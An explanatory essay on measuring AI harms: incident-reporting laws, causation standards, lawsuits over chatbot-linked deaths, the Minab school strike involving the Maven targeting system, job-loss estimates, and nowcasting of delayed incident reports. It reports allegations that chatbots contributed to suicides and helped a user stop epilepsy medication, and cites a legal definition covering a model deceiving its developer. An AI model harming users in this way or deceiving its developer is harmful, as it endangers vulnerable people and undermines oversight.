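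Old versions of the counts also remain in use. In March 2026, Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) still used the April 2025 figures, with a note that past years might have changed. The 2023 edition of the AI Index took a more cautious approach with a different database, AIAAIC. It ended its chart at 2021 because the entries for 2022 were still going through a lengthy verification process, according to The Decoder's *Incidents of AI misuse are rapidly increasing* (2023).

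### What mandatory reporting changes

Laws that require companies to report incidents could make counts less dependent on journalists. The EU's AI Act covers "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. California's SB 53 covers a narrower set of "critical safety incidents". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sets out the definitions and the main deadlines.

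| Rule | Who reports | First report due | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Companies responsible for "high-risk" AI systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Under the code, the same limits, plus 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | In force since August 2025 |
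| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Under the code, a developer must update its report on an incident at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Regulators should therefore receive several versions of the report on each case, much like the successive releases of a revised dataset.

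The deadlines begin when a company learns of an incident, so they don't shorten the time it takes to find out. The 15-year-old died in April 2026, and the lawsuit came that October. If OpenAI first learned of the death from the lawsuit, a report sent within ten days would still have arrived about six months after the death. Companies can also miss failures in their own systems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

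Many harms fall outside the rules. Under SB 53, an incident must involve death or injury caused by the theft of model weights or a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A suicide after conversations with a chatbot would not normally qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, uses the same definition. An earlier version of the act set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

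Hardly any of this information has to become public. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's national authorities and its AI Office receive different reports and have no duty to combine or publish them. SB 53 does not require individual reports to be made public either, but it requires California's Office of Emergency Services to produce an anonymised annual summary from 2027. For now, neither system produces a public count that forecasters could use to resolve a question. A future count would need a clear start date, because a rise in the first year of a reporting law could be due entirely to the new reporting requirement.

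Mengesha and colleagues found no jurisdiction outside the EU and the United States that required AI-specific incident reporting as of May 2026. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also includes China, where a 2023 regulation requires providers to report illegal content to the government. Whether that rule counts as incident reporting depends on whether illegal content is an incident.

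### The case for voluntary reporting

Companies know much more than journalists about why their systems fail, but a written record of harm can help someone sue them. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database (AIID), argues that this legal risk is a major reason companies do not share incidents. He cites a verdict against Meta and Google over social media addiction in March 2026, when about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. He favours the approach used in aviation, where people report mistakes because they expect others to learn from those mistakes without punishing anyone.

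Wei and Heim, who studied reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, explain that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability because fewer people will volunteer information to a regulator that can fine them for what they report. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for groups including pilots, air traffic controllers and technicians. Separate channels can also capture incidents that one channel would miss. In a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife, one central system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. The researchers estimated that 91% of collisions were recorded.

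Companies can leave their worst failures out of what they report. McGregor acknowledges that after eight years, the shared network of incident data he hoped for has not appeared. He now advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements without increasing the companies' liability. This could make products safer without adding any incidents to public counts.

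Totals from voluntary reporting are also hard to compare over time. If a company reports 10 incidents one year and 40 the next, the increase may reflect its trust in a new reporting scheme rather than more dangerous products. Mandatory reporting reduces this problem only where the law is clear and regulators enforce it, because companies still have to decide which events meet the legal definition of an incident.

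*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining mandatory reports from organisations with voluntary reports and reports from citizens. McGregor would have governments start with security incidents, which already have established reporting systems and more political support. A US bill introduced in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define a wider range of incidents and begin with voluntary reporting. Starting with security would add little information about deaths involving chatbots, which would still come mainly from families and their lawyers.

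## Deciding whether AI caused a harm

A death usually enters official records within days, but establishing whether an AI system helped cause it can take years and may never happen. The evidence is often in chat logs or military files that a company or a government controls. Even investigators with full access have to judge what would have happened without the AI.

Database editors, coroners, courts and accident investigators also apply different standards when deciding whether AI caused a harm, so the same death can appear in one count of AI harm and not in another.

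### Standards of causation

| Standard | Who applies it | What they must conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Implicated | Editors of the AI Incident Database | Someone alleges a harm or near harm that involves an AI system |
| Contributed | Coroners in England and Wales | The factor probably made a more than minimal contribution to the death |
| Substantial factor | Civil courts in California | The factor probably made more than a trivial contribution, and the harm would normally not have happened without it |
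| Probable cause | US transport accident investigators | The factor best explains the accident, with other contributing factors listed separately |

The database's standard is the easiest to meet. It does not strictly define harm and requires only a "plausible argument" that one occurred, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025). Editors also rarely have an official response from the developer or deployer. They began recording these responses in 2023, and only 5.8% of new incidents since then have had one.

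Coroners can take much longer. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old in London, died in November 2017 after seeing large amounts of social media content about self-harm, some of it selected by recommendation algorithms. In September 2022, nearly five years later, a coroner concluded that such content had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way. American death certificates are less likely to record such a finding, because they classify a death as, for example, a suicide or an accident and have no category for a chatbot's influence.

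Accident investigators usually have the best evidence. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board took 20 months to publish its conclusion. It found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone, and that Uber's weak safety procedures contributed. A count of deaths in which AI was implicated would include this one, but a count based on probable cause might not. Richards and colleagues note that most incidents in the AI Incident Database have had no such investigation.

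### A lawsuit that ended without a finding

The death of Sewell Setzer III shows how a case can close with the question of cause still open.

- **February 2024.** Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service that offers fictional characters to talk to.
- **October 2024.** His mother sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that the service was responsible for his death.
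- **May 2025.** A federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. At this stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks only whether they would justify a claim.
- **January 2026.** Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this and other lawsuits over young people's suicides and mental health, in a deal that CNN reported and Mengesha and colleagues cite.

Character.AI had argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covered its chatbots' output, and Google said it had not designed or managed the app. The parties settled 23 months after Setzer's death, before any jury had considered what caused it. A count of deaths in which AI was implicated could have included him from October 2024, but a count that required a court's finding would probably never include him.

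Companies also deny that their AI caused a harm. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. In a court filing in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if true, these points would not rule out causation. Someone already at risk may be easier to push towards suicide, and a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and do harm in another.

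In other cases, the AI's output leads to harm through several steps, and different experts have to assess each one. Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, died in 2026 after she stopped taking her anti-seizure medication. Her parents sued OpenAI in late October. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes their allegation that ChatGPT designed her schedule for reducing the dose. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death. A doctor may be able to say whether stopping the drug killed her. The chat logs may be the best evidence of her intentions, and so of whether she would have stopped anyway, perhaps with a schedule from another website.

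The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, partly over alleged harms to children. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the eight states had coordinated their suits, used the same lawyers and filed complaints with large identical passages. The suits are closer to one set of allegations than to eight independent assessments. OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

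Counts of news reports can mislead in the same way. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries for 2025 in the OECD's incident monitor that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm. After they removed duplicates and general stories about chatbots, three individual cases remained.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, calls the strike the deadliest reported in the war. US forces were using the Maven Smart System, AI-enabled software from Palantir that helps select targets.

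- **March.** An investigation began, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.
- **19 June.** The investigation was in its final stages, KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported.
- **13 July.** Members of Congress demanded the findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported.
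- **17 September.** Experts commissioned by the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.
- **20 September.** IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) described an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system.
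- **15 October.** The Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).
- **26 November.** The Pentagon had still not released its findings, O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reported.

There is still no final death toll, but the estimates are fairly close. Middle East Eye's *UN investigates strike on Iranian girls' school* gives at least 175 deaths, Iranian state media reported 168, and O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives the UN experts' minimum as 178 civilians killed in two strikes, 22 of them at a different site, which leaves 156 at the school. The highest estimate for the school is 12% above the lowest, but a count of deaths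 caused by AI could include all 156 or none of them.

The UN experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which would rule out a stray missile. The reported Pentagon findings may explain why US forces targeted a school, but *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) attributes them to a Bloomberg investigation that relied on officials involved in the review. Without the report, outsiders cannot tell how much weight the reviewers gave each factor.

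Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and said a human makes the final decision.

Publishing the report might not settle whether the strike would have happened without AI, because that depends on what would have replaced the AI. If analysts had drawn up the same list of targets from the same outdated intelligence, the school would still have been hit. American forces have made terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. But with Maven's help, US and Israeli forces hit more than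 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war. A slower process might have left the school off the first day's list, or given someone time to check what the building was. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that military operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review the intelligence behind each target.

A strike can also have several necessary causes. If this one would not have happened without any one of the outdated intelligence, the staffing cuts and the reliance on AI, all 156 deaths count toward each factor, and the three counts add up to 468. Counts for different causes can therefore total more than the number of people who died, and a large count for AI does not mean that other causes mattered less.

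### How many deaths, without knowing which

Researchers can sometimes estimate how many deaths a factor caused without being able to say which ones. Suppose that two similar groups each contain a million people, and only one group uses chatbots. Over a year, 120 chatbot users die by suicide, compared with 100 people in the other group. If chatbots prevented no deaths, they caused 20 of the 120. With no other information, the chance that they caused any particular user's death is

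(120 − 100) ÷ 120 = 17%.

A court that requires a probability above 50% would reject all 120 claims on this evidence, so the count of successful claims would be zero. If 250 users had died instead, the chance that a chatbot caused any given death would be (250 − 100) ÷ 250 = 60%. The court could then accept all 250 claims, even though chatbots caused only 150 of the deaths. Real courts also have evidence about individuals, such as chat logs, which can make some claims much stronger than others.

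The estimate of 20 deaths is only a net figure. The groups would differ by the same amount if chatbots had caused 50 deaths and prevented 30.

### Two measures of jobs lost to AI

Attributed counts and excess estimates of job losses can differ widely. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 US layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covered in Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from the pre-pandemic trend. The report suggests AI as one possible cause.

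| | Goldman Sachs | Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US |
|---|---|---|
| Type of figure | Attributed count | Excess estimate (here, a shortfall) |
| What it measures | Layoffs over 42 months | Missing jobs at one point in time |
| Who or what decides the cause | The employer | Nobody; the figure includes every cause of the shortfall |
| Main omission | People whom companies never hired | Jobs outside white-collar work |

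The two figures barely overlap. Burning Glass and RAISE US say the shortfall comes from people companies never hired, and a count of layoffs leaves those people out. The units also differ, because a worker laid off in 2023 stays in Goldman's total even after finding another job.

The count of layoffs attributed to AI depends on what companies choose to say. An executive may blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales, because investors like to hear about efficiency. Another may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. The count could therefore be too high or too low, even as a measure of layoffs caused by AI.

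The excess estimate depends on its baseline, as it does with pandemic deaths. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. The other 800,000 jobs in the shortfall are growth above the April 2023 level that the trend predicted but that didn't happen. If the trend had predicted 10,000 fewer new jobs a month from early 2020, the baseline would now be about 800,000 lower and the shortfall would be about 700,000.

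Even a perfect baseline for white-collar jobs would not isolate AI's effect. White-collar employment began to fall about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which is very early for AI to have had a large effect. Other possible causes include US interest rates, which had just risen from near zero to about 5%, and heavy hiring by many technology companies during the pandemic. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period, which makes a general recession an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out causes that mainly affect office work. Comparing jobs that AI can do with similar office jobs that it can't would provide stronger evidence.

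Neither figure is the true number of jobs lost to AI, which could lie outside the range between them. Both leave out jobs that AI creates. Goldman estimates that construction jobs tied to data centres are 319,000 above trend, which is more than the number of layoffs it counts. Subtracting one from the other would be a mistake, because the construction figure is an excess estimate and the layoff figure is an attributed count.

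### When an excess estimate can detect harm

An excess estimate can reveal harm from AI only if the effect is large compared with the usual error in the baseline. The pandemic met this condition easily, since WHO estimated that deaths in 2021 were about 18% higher than expected.

Layoffs attributed to AI are too few to detect in national layoff figures, even if companies were right about the cause of every one. Goldman's total of 208,000 averages about 5,000 a month, while US employers typically lay off or discharge around 1.7 million people a month. The national figure often changes by more than 100,000 from one month to the next for other reasons.

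An example shows how to check this in advance. Suppose that chatbots cause 50 suicides a year in a country that would otherwise expect 50,000, roughly the number in the United States. Forecasts of the expected number are typically wrong by 2%, or 1,000 deaths. Deaths also vary by chance, typically by about the square root of the expected number, which is 224. Together these give a typical error of

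√(1,000² + 224²) = 1,025 deaths.

By a common statistical convention, an excess stands out if it is more than 1.96 times the typical error, or about 2,008 deaths here. The table compares this with a case in which all 50 deaths occur in a narrow group with 400 expected deaths, such as teenagers who use one app heavily.

| | Whole country | Narrow group |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths expected without chatbots | 50,000 | 400 |
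| Typical error | 1,025 | 21.5 |
| Excess needed to stand out | 2,008 | 42 |
| Deaths that chatbots cause | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that the excess stands out | about 3% | about 64% |

The 50 deaths are almost impossible to detect in data for the whole country. An excess would stand out in 2.5% of years even if chatbots caused no deaths. For an 80% chance of detection, chatbots would have to cause about 2,900 deaths a year nationally, but only about 60 in the narrow group.

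Researchers have to choose the group before looking at the results. If they check 40 groups in which chatbots had no effect, they should expect about one to show a false excess. They also need records of who used the app, because death certificates don't show this.

Attributed counts work better for harms that are rare but leave clear evidence. Some harms suit neither method because they are too private for case reports and too small to change national totals. For these, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from AI companies. They cite OpenAI's October 2025 figure that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With roughly 850 million weekly users at the end of 2025, that would be nearly 1.3 million people a week. The figure indicates how many people may be at risk, but estimating how many ChatGPT harmed or helped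 would require tracking what happened to them afterwards.

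## Estimating the reports still to come

Even when compilers agree on what counts as an AI harm, their figures for the latest months are incomplete. A nowcast estimates how many reports are still missing, based on how quickly reports for earlier months arrived. Actuaries developed the method for insurance claims, according to *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing*, and epidemiologists now use it to track outbreaks.

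### A table of counts by month and age

Nowcasting starts from a table with a row for each event month and a column for each age, the time since that month ended. The invented figures below show five months from a list of AI incidents as it stood on 31 December 2028. Each number is the total of reports received by that age.

| Event month | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
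| December 2026 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| December 2027 | 9 | 11 | 14 | 18 | |
| June 2028 | 8 | 13 | 15 | | |
| September 2028 | 8 | 12 | | | |
| November 2028 | 6 | | | | |

The blank cells cover dates that haven't arrived yet. Epidemiologists call this table a reporting triangle because the filled cells form a triangle. The rows have had different amounts of time to fill in, so comparing their latest figures (20, 18, 15, 12 and 6) makes incidents appear to fall steeply. The counts at one month (7, 9, 8, 8 and 6) change much less.

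To measure how fast counts grow, the analyst takes all the months that have reached two neighbouring ages and divides their total count at the later age by their total at the earlier one. Four of the months are at least three months old, and their total grew from 32 at one month to 48 at three months, a factor of 1.5. The factors for later ages are 45 ÷ 36 = 1.25, 36 ÷ 30 = 1.2 and 20 ÷ 18 = 1.11.

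If no reports arrive after 24 months, completeness at 12 months is 1 ÷ 1.11 = 90%. Dividing that by 1.2 gives 75% at six months, and the same steps give 60% at three months and 40% at one month. This list fills in faster than the earlier example of chatbot deaths, which was 25% complete after one month.

If N reports will eventually arrive and a share c of them has arrived so far, the current count should be about N × c. Rearranging gives

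eventual count = current count ÷ completeness.

The 12 reports received so far for September 2028 therefore give an estimated total of 12 ÷ 0.60 = 20 reports. CDC's *NVSS methods drug adjustment* describes the same correction for overdose deaths, in which the agency divides the provisional count by its completeness.

The oldest ages always have the least data. In this table, the last growth factor comes from a single month, and every nowcast for a younger month depends on it.

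### How wide the range should be

The estimate of 20 could easily be wrong even if the 60% is right. Suppose that each of the N reports has the same chance c of having arrived by now, independently of the others. The current count then has a variance of Nc(1 − c), as in a series of tosses of a biased coin. Dividing the count by c divides the variance by c², which leaves N(1 − c) ÷ c. Replacing the unknown N with n ÷ c, where n is the current count, gives a typical error of

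√(n(1 − c)) ÷ c = √(12 × 0.4) ÷ 0.6 = 3.7 reports.

A 95% range extends 1.96 typical errors in each direction, so here it runs from about 13 to 27. The lower end cannot be below the current count.

| Event month | Current count | Completeness | Nowcast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | 18 | 90% | 20 | 18–23 |
| June 2028 | 15 | 75% | 20 | 15–25 |
| September 2028 | 12 | 60% | 20 | 13–27 |
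| November 2028 | 6 | 40% | 15 | 6–24 |

The November nowcast is five lower than the others, but its range includes 20, so the table is not good evidence of a fall.

Real ranges should be wider than these. Completeness is an estimate, and if the true figure at three months were 50%, the 12 reports would imply an eventual total of 24. Reports also don't arrive independently, since one newspaper investigation can reveal several incidents at once.

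Past errors are a better guide to the width of the range. In *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026) make nowcasts for earlier dates, using only the reports available then, and compare them with what arrived later. The spread of these errors sets the current range. For COVID-19 hospital admissions in Germany, their 95% ranges contained the later figure 96% of the time. The method needs a long history, which makes it difficult to use for AI incidents. By default, it uses three times as many periods as the longest delay, so a list that takes 24 months to fill in would need six years of monthly counts.

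Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*, had already tested eight methods on these admissions in real time. Most methods cut the error in the uncorrected figures by about 80%, but most of the uncertainty ranges were too narrow. The two methods with the most realistic ranges both based them on past errors.

Most teams had also assumed that no reports would arrive after about 40 days. The figures still rose by more than 3% after day 70, so most nowcasts were slightly too low. The 24-month limit in the invented table is the same kind of assumption. If 5% of reports took longer than that, completeness at three months would be 57%, and 12 reports by then would imply an eventual total of 21.

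### When the count is zero

Division fails when no reports have arrived. Zero divided by 40% is zero, and the formula for the typical error also gives zero, so the method would predict with certainty that no reports will ever come. But if two reports will eventually arrive, there is a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) that neither arrives in the first month. With five reports, the chance that none arrives in that month is still about 8%.

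One remedy is to assume that, before any reports arrive, every eventual total is equally likely. The average eventual total is then

(n + 1) ÷ c − 1.

For zero reports at one month, this gives 1 ÷ 0.4 − 1 = 1.5. It barely changes estimates from larger counts. For example, 12 reports at three months would imply 20.7 instead of 20. If the list has a reliable long-run average, the analyst can use that instead. For a harm that averages two reports a month, 60% of them would normally still be missing after one month, so the nowcast would be 1.2.

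The problem is common with AI incidents. Abraham and colleagues studied 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles over 128 months, and 73 of those months had no incidents.

### A delay correction for AI incidents

Abraham and colleagues asked whether incident counts could show what phase a harm is in, as disease counts do for an epidemic. Their six phases include rapid expansion, a persistently high level, and a low level achieved through safeguards. They correct the counts for delay, then adjust for exposure and media attention where they have suitable data. They applied this method to two sets of incidents from the AI Incident Database.

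| | Self-driving vehicles | Deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2014 to February 2025 | March 2017 to September 2025 |
| Incidents | 75 | 296 |
| Reports | 565 | 1,114 |
| Delay | Mean of 170 days | Median of 1 day and mean of 17 days after 2021 |
| Months corrected | Last 6 | Last 4 |

The researchers calculated each delay by subtracting the incident date from the report date. They dropped negative delays and delays of more than five years, which typically made up 8–13% of records. They do not say whether they measured the delay to an incident's first report or to every report. Their general description suggests every report, so the 170 days may be an average over all news stories. For deepfakes, they mention a "discovery lag" and the share of incidents captured within four months, which suggests they used only the first report.

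Only the first report of an incident adds to the count. The self-driving incidents average 7.5 reports each, some of them published long after the event. For example, the fatal Uber crash in Tempe was in the news again 20 months later, when investigators published their findings. Including such later reports when estimating the delay makes it look too long and the correction too large.

The measured delay may also leave out the time that incidents wait for an editor. The AI Incident Database records the day a source published each report, and a median delay of one day almost certainly means the time until publication. A nowcast of the database's own total would also have to allow for the editors' backlog, which analysts could measure by comparing saved copies of the database.

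The six-month window for self-driving vehicles does not fit the delay model. The researchers fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the natural logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve, here with a mean of 2.84 and a standard deviation of 2.59. Half of the delays are then shorter than e^2.84 = 17 days, but a few are extremely long. The window is supposed to be the time within which 95% of reports arrive. In the fitted model, that takes

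e^(2.84 + 1.645 × 2.59) ≈ 1,210 days, or 3.3 years.

Even if delays of more than five years are left out, as the researchers did, the model implies that it takes about 20 months for 95% of reports to arrive. The full model implies completeness of 59% after one month, 74% after three, 82% after six, 88% after 12 and 93% after 24. The researchers don't correct a count that is seven months old, although the model implies that about a sixth of the reports are still missing. Either the correction window is too short or, if 95% of the observed delays really were under six months, the fitted curve greatly exaggerates the long delays.

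The four-month window for deepfakes fits better, because 97.7% of incidents after 2021 were reported within that time. The researchers also limited the corrected count for the latest month to five times the raw count. That limit should rarely matter, because the median delay is one day. At least half of a month's incidents should already be reported when the month ends, so the corrected count should be no more than about double the raw count.

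Their main finding on deepfakes hardly depends on the nowcast. After adjusting for media attention and the availability of deepfake software, they found that risk rose in March 2022 and stayed at the higher level for 43 months. The nowcast corrected only four of those months. The measure of exposure is a bigger weakness because it is based on the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, rather than on how often people make deepfakes.

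### The test against California's collision reports

For self-driving vehicles, Abraham and colleagues could check the database against a much fuller record. California requires companies that test these vehicles on public roads to report collisions within ten days and miles driven each year. The researchers compared the two records from January 2019 to February 2025. They give this period as 85 months, but the dates span only 74.

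The monthly counts had a correlation of 0.123, where 1 would mean they rose and fell in perfect proportion and 0 would mean they had no linear relationship. The researchers then shifted one series by up to six months in either direction, in case news coverage came later. The highest correlation was 0.199, with the database two months behind, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Even at 0.199, collisions would account for only about 4% of the monthly variation in incidents.

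The researchers also used each record separately to assign every month to a phase. The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible:

(0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Phases based on the database therefore matched phases based on the official reports only about as often as expected by chance.

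The robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the risk from self-driving vehicles measured in the database rose slightly over the following months. The researchers attribute this rise to a surge in press coverage.

The two records don't match partly because they cover different things. The official reports include minor collisions, while the database includes incidents outside California and some that were not crashes, such as allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

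The database also never recorded more than four incidents in a month, and such small counts are noisy. If collisions averaged 10 a month with a standard deviation of 5, and journalists covered a random 8% of them, the correlation would be only about 0.4, even though the news record was a fair sample. The actual correlation was much lower, so small counts probably don't fully explain it.

The researchers used the mileage data to calculate a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles from December 2020 to November 2024. The rate appeared to fall while the raw count stayed flat, but the fall was not statistically significant.

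Abraham and colleagues conclude that a model cannot reliably identify a harm's phase from the database alone. They propose panels of experts who also know where companies are using a system. As an illustration, they used database entries to determine when Cruise entered and left California. They did not test the idea with an independent panel that had not seen the official reports.

### Why underreporting remains

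Adjusting for delay does not correct for underreporting. A collision that no journalist ever covers is missing from every cell in its row of the reporting triangle, so it has no effect on the growth factors.

From December 2020 to November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents involving self-driving vehicles, or 0.8 a month, while companies reported roughly ten collisions a month in California. The correction for late reports doesn't narrow this gap for older months, because it multiplies a month's count by 1 once no more reports are expected for that month.

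Multiplying the database count by another factor, such as 12, would make sense only if journalists covered a stable share of collisions. The weak correlation suggests that they don't. Mengesha and colleagues instead treat database counts as a reasonable lower bound for most harms. A nowcast of such a count estimates the final lower bound, and the true number of harms may be far higher.

### When the delay changes

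Dividing a recent count by past completeness works only if recent months fill in at the same pace as older ones. *Joint Bayesian Nowcasting of Severe Acute Respiratory Illness and COVID‐19 Positives in Brazil* notes that delays can vary with the efficiency and resources of the reporting system. For overdose deaths, CDC's *Provisional County-Level Drug Overdose Death Counts* says that the size of the shortfall is unknown until the data are final, typically 11 to 12 months after the year ends.

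Media attention can make journalists report incidents faster. If the share of reports that arrive within one month rises from 40% to 60%, a month that will eventually have 20 reports has 12 at that point. Dividing 12 by the old 40% gives an estimate of 30, which is 50% too high.

Estimating completeness from only recent data reduces this error. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) uses only the most recent days of data so that the estimated delays can change. However, using less data makes the estimates noisier. When Johnson and colleagues halved the history they used for German hospital admissions, their error score rose by 8%, and doubling the history reduced the score by 6%. But in English norovirus data, versions of the method that used older data to treat each weekday separately did worse, apparently because delays had changed.

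Attention can also bring in reports of incidents that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. This raises the eventual count, so a nowcast can estimate that count correctly and still give a false impression of the harm. Abraham and colleagues tried to separate the effect of attention from real changes in harm by including Google searches for "deepfake" in their model. Searches one standard deviation above average were associated with 88% more incidents, but the estimate was not statistically significant. Adjusting for searches can also remove part of the real change, because serious incidents lead people to search.

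A lawsuit can add several old incidents at once. Suppose one filed in late 2028 had revealed seven more incidents from December 2026, raising that month's total from 20 to 27. The last growth factor would rise from 1.11 to 1.5, and the nowcast for September 2028 would also rise from 20 to 27, although nobody had learned anything new about September. Analysts can avoid this by keeping a separate table for incidents that first came to light in court. If there are too few for a separate table, they can calculate the nowcast with and without the lawsuit and publish both.

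Lawyers may also slow reporting by advising families to say nothing until they file a lawsuit. Early counts would then be less complete than usual, and nowcasts would be too low. Something similar happened in the German state of Saxony in November 2021, when overwhelmed hospitals fell behind with their reports and most of the models that Wolffram and colleagues tested underestimated admissions. The organisers knew about the disruption and posted a warning on their website. People compiling AI incidents could do the same when they know a large case is holding back reports.

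Combining several models can limit the error when one of them produces poor estimates after a change. After unusually low reporting over Easter 2022, one model in the German test produced an extremely wide range for the state of Lower Saxony. This distorted the average of the models' estimates but did not affect the median.

Bulk additions depend more on the compilers' workload than on recent events. When editors of the AI Incident Database work through old news stories, as they did in mid-2026, the counts for many past months can rise at once. If the editors mark these entries, analysts can leave them out when estimating the normal pace of additions, then add a separate allowance for the remaining backlog. To estimate that allowance, they would need to know how many submissions are waiting for review.

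Bulk deletions cause the opposite error, an overestimate, because the simple correction can only raise a count. In January 2022, someone removed a batch of apparently faulty hospital records from the data for Bremen, another German state. Nowcasts made before the deletion were considerably too high. A compiler who expects to reject some cases can estimate the usual rejection rate from older months and lower the estimate accordingly.

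For a new kind of harm, analysts have no data from older months to show how complete recent counts are. They can borrow completeness figures from another harm only if the delays are similar. When Johnson and colleagues used delays for the whole German population to nowcast individual age groups, their error score rose by 14% overall. It more than doubled for children under five, whose admissions usually entered the record faster. Using completeness figures for deepfakes to nowcast deaths linked to chatbots could produce much larger errors. Analysts would treat a three-month-old count as almost complete, but the lawsuit over the 15-year-old who died in April 2026 came nearly six months after the death.

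## Rules for resolving questions whose answer may change

Even a good nowcast comes with a range, but an administrator needs a single answer to resolve a question. Question writers therefore have to choose which version of a count will decide the answer before anyone knows how much the versions will differ. US employment figures are a good test of the options because the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes several estimates for each month on a fixed schedule.

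### One month's jobs, three answers

Suppose a question had asked whether US employers added at least 50,000 jobs in September 2026.

| Release | Estimated change in jobs, September 2026 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2 October 2026 | +29,000 | No |
| Second, a month later | +60,000 | Yes |
| Third, 4 December 2026 | +3,000 | No |

The first figure comes from *U.S. adds 29,000 jobs in September, unemployment edges up* (Brown and Irwin, 2026), and the other two come from *The Employment Situation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The bureau attributes such revisions to additional reports from businesses and government agencies and to recalculated seasonal factors, which remove regular yearly patterns such as holiday hiring.

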